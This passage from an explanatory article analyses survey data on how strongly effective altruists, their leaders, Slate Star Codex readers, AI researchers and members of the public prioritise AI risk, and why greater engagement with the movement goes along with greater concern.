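Even so, the reader's point must hold for many people. About 70% of respondents rated AI a top or near-top priority in 2024, while only about 46% agreed with the statement in 2022, and agreement has fallen slightly since. Even if everyone who agreed also rated AI highly, about a third of those who gave AI a high rating would not have endorsed the statement. Some of them may care a great deal about the distant future without thinking it matters more than anything else.

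## Whether more engaged people are more concerned

People who are more involved in effective altruism tend to rate AI risk higher. The EA Survey has included a question on engagement since 2019, and the pattern has appeared in every full edition since then.

Respondents rate their own engagement on a five-point scale. Level two includes people who have read a few articles, level four includes those who have been to an EA Global conference or applied for career coaching, and level five includes those who help to run a local group or work for an effective altruist organisation. Elsey and Moss call the top two levels "high engagement" and the other three "low engagement". About 55% of respondents were in the high-engagement group in 2022.

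| | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only longtermist causes their highest rating, 2022 | 47% | 26% |
| Gave only neartermist causes their highest rating, 2022 | 13% | 31% |
| Average share of resources for longtermist causes, 2024 | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Average share for near-term causes that help humans, 2024 | 29.6% | 45.8% |

In 2022, highly engaged respondents gave AI risk the highest average rating of any cause. They still rated global poverty highly, but lower than less engaged respondents did. They rated climate change especially low, while less engaged respondents rated it above most other causes.

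AI is only part of the difference, though. In 2024, highly engaged respondents gave near-term human causes 16.2 points less than other respondents did, but gave longtermist causes only 9.2 points more. Most of the remaining 7 points went to animals. In the 2023–24 supplementary survey, highly engaged people gave AI a larger share of resources than less engaged people did, but they still gave the largest share to global health.

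The split also affects how far we can trust the survey's overall figures, because nobody knows how many effective altruists are highly engaged. Among respondents, 55% are highly engaged, so the share giving only longtermist causes their highest rating is 0.55 × 47 + 0.45 × 26, or about 38%, against 21% for neartermist causes. If only 20% of the whole movement were highly engaged, and respondents are typical of other people at their level of engagement, the shares across the movement would be about 30% and 27%. If fewer than roughly 13% were highly engaged, neartermist causes would be ahead.

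The same arithmetic suggests that the changing mix of respondents did little to raise support for longtermist causes. The highly engaged made up 44% of the sample in 2019. If they had still made up 44% in 2022, the 38% would have been about 35%.

The earlier surveys fit the pattern, with one exception. In 2020, support for longtermist causes rose with engagement and support for neartermist causes fell. But in 2019, people who reported no engagement favored "the long-term future" more than mildly or moderately engaged people did, even though they gave AI some of its lowest ratings. They may have been thinking of climate change, since 46% of respondents who made climate change a top priority picked the long-term future when they had to choose one broad area.

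### Allowing for age, gender and other differences

Highly engaged people might rate AI higher only because they are younger, say, or more often male. Rethink Priorities checks this with multiple regression, which estimates how much each of several characteristics contributes when the others stay the same. The 2024 model for AI risk has this form:

rating = *a* + *b*₁ × age + *b*₂ × year of joining + *b*₃ × white + *b*₄ × man + *b*₅ × student + *b*₆ × highly engaged

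The last four characteristics equal 1 for yes and 0 for no. If *b*₆ were 0.5, a highly engaged person would on average rate AI half a point higher than a less engaged person of the same age, gender, ethnicity, student status and year of joining.

Elsey and Moss's 2022 models also included whether respondents lived in the United States. Rethink Priorities dropped this variable from the 2024 models after finding that a few countries, such as India and the Philippines, accounted for most of its apparent effect.

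One outcome in 2022 was a person's average rating for AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks, minus their average rating for global poverty and mental health. Highly engaged people had substantially higher scores, as did younger people and men. Being white made a slight difference, and being a student made very little. Across the causes, engagement tended to have the largest coefficient, and it was again the strongest predictor in 2024.

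That isn't very surprising, because the other predictors are less directly related to views on AI. People choose jobs, conferences and friends partly because of their opinions about AI, whereas those opinions can't affect their age. Engagement may therefore result from people's views on causes as well as influence them.

Engagement is the strongest predictor, but all the predictors are fairly weak. The 2019 models had many more predictors, including membership of online groups, and still explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in people's answers, leaving most of the difference in how effective altruists rate AI unexplained.

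The effects of gender and engagement can depend on each other. In the *EA Survey 2018 Series*, 22.6% of men and 9.3% of women made AI a top priority. But among highly engaged respondents in 2020, men and others gave longtermist causes similar support.

The regressions can't control for what people believed before they joined, what their friends think, which jobs were open to them, or who has left. Controlling for people's present beliefs could hide a real effect of involvement, because involvement may convince people that the long-term future matters most, which may then lead them to rate AI higher.

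### Why engagement and concern go together

Involvement may persuade people that AI is dangerous. People who already think so may also get more involved, and people who disagree may leave. Or the same traits, such as a taste for long shots and a distrust of conventional opinion, may draw people to effective altruism and make them worry about AI.

The best evidence for persuasion comes from the 2019 survey, in which 42% of respondents said they had changed their main cause since joining, most of them from global poverty. Rethink Charity found that 53% of those who had changed now chose the long-term future as their broad cause area. Of everyone who chose the long-term future, 55% had changed cause since joining, compared with 16% of those who chose global poverty. Highly engaged people were also more likely to have changed cause.

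More than half of the people who prioritized the long-term future had adopted that priority after they arrived. The other 45% said they had held it from the start, so persuasion can't be the whole explanation. People can also change cause without changing their minds. One effective altruist wrote that they might look like a convert to longtermism, but were fairly agnostic and had put the community's preferences above their own.

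How people came to effective altruism matters too. In the 2019 survey, LessWrong members had 2.5 times the odds of other respondents of making AI a top priority, after allowing for the other predictors. For example, if one in six non-members did so (odds of 1 to 5), one in three otherwise similar members would (odds of 1 to 2). People who came through Giving What We Can, which asks members to pledge part of their income to charity, were 10 percentage points more likely to choose global poverty. Many of these people had probably formed a view before they became engaged.

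The engagement scale may favour people who work on AI. A doctor who gives a fifth of her salary to malaria charities could be as committed as anyone, but may not put herself at the top level because she doesn't run a group or work for an effective altruist organisation. One reader made this objection to the 2022 results. Rethink Priorities agreed that engagement isn't the same as commitment, but replied that people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge also leaned towards longtermist causes, which the wording of the scale doesn't easily explain.

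The share of members who are worried about AI can rise because unworried members leave, just as it can when members change their minds. Suppose 100 people join and 30 of them are worried. Over five years, half of the other 70 leave and nobody changes their mind. Of the 65 who remain, 30 would be worried, or 46%. A survey would give the same percentage if nobody had left and 16 of the 70 had become worried.

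In 2019, disagreement about causes was the second most common reason survey respondents gave for having become less interested in effective altruism over the past year. These respondents were still interested enough to fill in the survey, and it is unknown how many people have left over such disagreements. A member of the survey team, commenting on the 2018 results, knew many people who talked about leaving because of the movement's priorities, but none who had left.

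If unconcerned people left steadily, or if time in the movement were enough to persuade them, people who joined long ago should be much more longtermist than newcomers. In the 2020 data, the differences between these groups were mostly small at any given level of engagement. But among people who joined in the same year, the more engaged were more longtermist. This counts against explanations that depend only on the passage of time. Close involvement could still persuade people, or people who are already concerned could become involved quickly.

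In 2022, highly engaged respondents were more likely than less engaged ones to accept low-probability, high-impact projects and less likely to want effective altruists to defer to mainstream experts. They could have held these attitudes before joining or picked them up from other members.

Following the same people over several years would settle some of this. In the example above, researchers would see either 35 people leave or 16 change their answers. They could also see whether a person's rating of AI rose before or after they became more involved. But researchers would have to keep in touch with people who had left, who have little reason to answer. Even then, a breakthrough in AI might make someone both more worried and more active in the same year.

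### AE Studio's poll

A 2024 poll by AE Studio, a company that works on AI alignment, seems to contradict the pattern. The roughly 250 active effective altruists it polled rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk. About 45% rejected the idea that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, and about 25% accepted it. AE Studio called these views lukewarm. When asked to predict the community's answers, however, the respondents put AI risk near the top.

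David Moss of Rethink Priorities replied that effective altruists are divided rather than lukewarm, and that the more engaged favour longtermist causes. AE Studio answered that almost everyone in its sample was highly engaged, so engagement couldn't explain the difference. But Moss pointed to more than 500 EA Survey respondents who worked for effective altruist organisations and more than 800 who did direct work on a cause. Both groups rated AI risk and biosecurity highest.

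Moss also suggested that people may dislike the movement having a "primary focus" even if they personally favour longtermist causes. AE Studio had a separate survey for technical alignment researchers and intended this one for effective altruists who did not do such work. That excluded many of the people most likely to prioritise AI, so the sample could be highly engaged and still give AI unusually low priority. In any case, a poll of only active people can't show whether they are more concerned than inactive ones.

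### The movement's leaders

In 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed people it had invited to its Leaders' Forum, a meeting for senior staff and other experienced people in the movement. It asked what share of effective altruism's resources each cause should get over the next five years, and 33 of the 56 invitees replied. On average they allotted 54.3% to long-term causes, 23.5% to short-term ones and 20.3% to "meta" work, such as building the movement and researching which causes to support.

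Respondents to the 2023–24 supplement gave 39.2% to AI and other existential risks, 15 percentage points less than the leaders had given long-term causes. The gap may be wider, because the supplement had no separate category for meta work. Excluding the meta and "other" categories, the leaders' long-term share is about 70% and the supplement's is about 42%. But the two surveys were more than four years apart, and the leaders' figure includes some long-term work unrelated to existential risk.

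The difference is smaller for AI alone. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours reports that people at a similar meeting in 2020 wanted 28% of resources to go to AI, compared with 23.2% in the supplement. They wanted 9% to go to global poverty, compared with 29.7% in the supplement.

In *New data suggests the leaders' priorities represent the core of the community* (2020), Todd argued that the leaders' views were close to those of the most engaged members.

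| Group, 2019 | What the figures measure | Longtermist | Near-term | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' Forum (33 people) | Average share of resources | 54% | 24% | 20% |
| Engagement level 5 (about 450) | Share of people choosing it as top cause | 48% | 24% | 28% |
| Engagement levels 4 and 5 (about 900) | Share of people choosing it as top cause | 43% | 33% | 24% |

Among people at level 3, the most popular causes were global poverty (29.8%) and climate change (19.5%). Todd concluded that the main divide was between the movement's core and its newer or less involved members, not between the leaders and the core.

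The figures support that description, although a preferred cause isn't the same as a share of a budget. They don't show that the leaders are right, or that the core came to agree with them by weighing the arguments. Todd acknowledged that the comparison might be circular, since it may be hard to get a job at an effective altruist organisation without already favouring longtermism. Several readers added that a movement's core will come to resemble its leaders if everyone who disagrees leaves.

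### Readers of Slate Star Codex

In 2016, Alexander tested whether reading an essay could make people more concerned about AI. He assigned thousands of his readers to one of five essays based on the last digit of their birth date. Four were about the dangers of AI, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that concern about AI rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and that about two thirds of the effect remained a month later.

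Participants read different essays depending on their birth dates, so existing interest in AI can't explain why those who read the AI essays ended up more concerned than the placebo group. Some may have been humouring a writer they liked, as one reader suggested, though that would be less likely to last a month. The effect of a single essay was small, but active effective altruists may read and hear dozens of such arguments over the years. Nobody knows whether the effects add up or come mostly from the first few essays.

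Among the same readers, how much they knew about the AI risk debate correlated fairly strongly (0.47) with how important they thought it was. Alexander's explanation was that people study the subject partly because they think it matters.

This correlation concerns knowledge of a debate, which people can have without belonging to any community, so it doesn't show that the engagement pattern found among effective altruists also holds for Alexander's readers. The high ratings from LessWrong members in the EA Survey don't show that it holds on LessWrong either, because everyone in that comparison was already involved in effective altruism. The LessWrong census includes questions about how much of the Sequences people have read and whether they work in AI, so an analyst with the individual answers could compare estimates of catastrophe across those groups.

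### AI researchers and the public

Engagement with effective altruism is also different from knowledge of AI. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 people who had written papers on AI. When they asked what worried the researchers most, only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, and another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%.

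These researchers know far more about AI than the average effective altruist, so expertise alone evidently doesn't make extinction someone's main worry. But the 3.4% is not comparable with the 35% of effective altruists who made AI risk a top priority in 2024, because the effective altruists were rating AI against malaria and factory farming, not against other problems with AI. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction may still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. The researchers answered in June and July 2024, almost two years before the paper came out, and only about 5% of those invited completed the survey.

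Members of the public can give high probabilities of human extinction from AI without being very worried about AI. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and adjusted the results to match the population. The median was 15% and the mean 26%, but the most common answer was around 1%. About 68% worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in their daily lives.

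The 15% isn't directly comparable with the 30% median in the 2024 LessWrong census, because the census question included every cause of catastrophe and didn't require extinction. The public's answers also depend heavily on the format of the question. In an earlier American poll, Rethink Priorities offered verbal answers instead of percentages, and an estimated 66% of adults thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In a British poll in 2024, Rethink Priorities asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, and about 9% named AI. The year before, the polling company YouGov offered a list of causes, and 17% chose AI.
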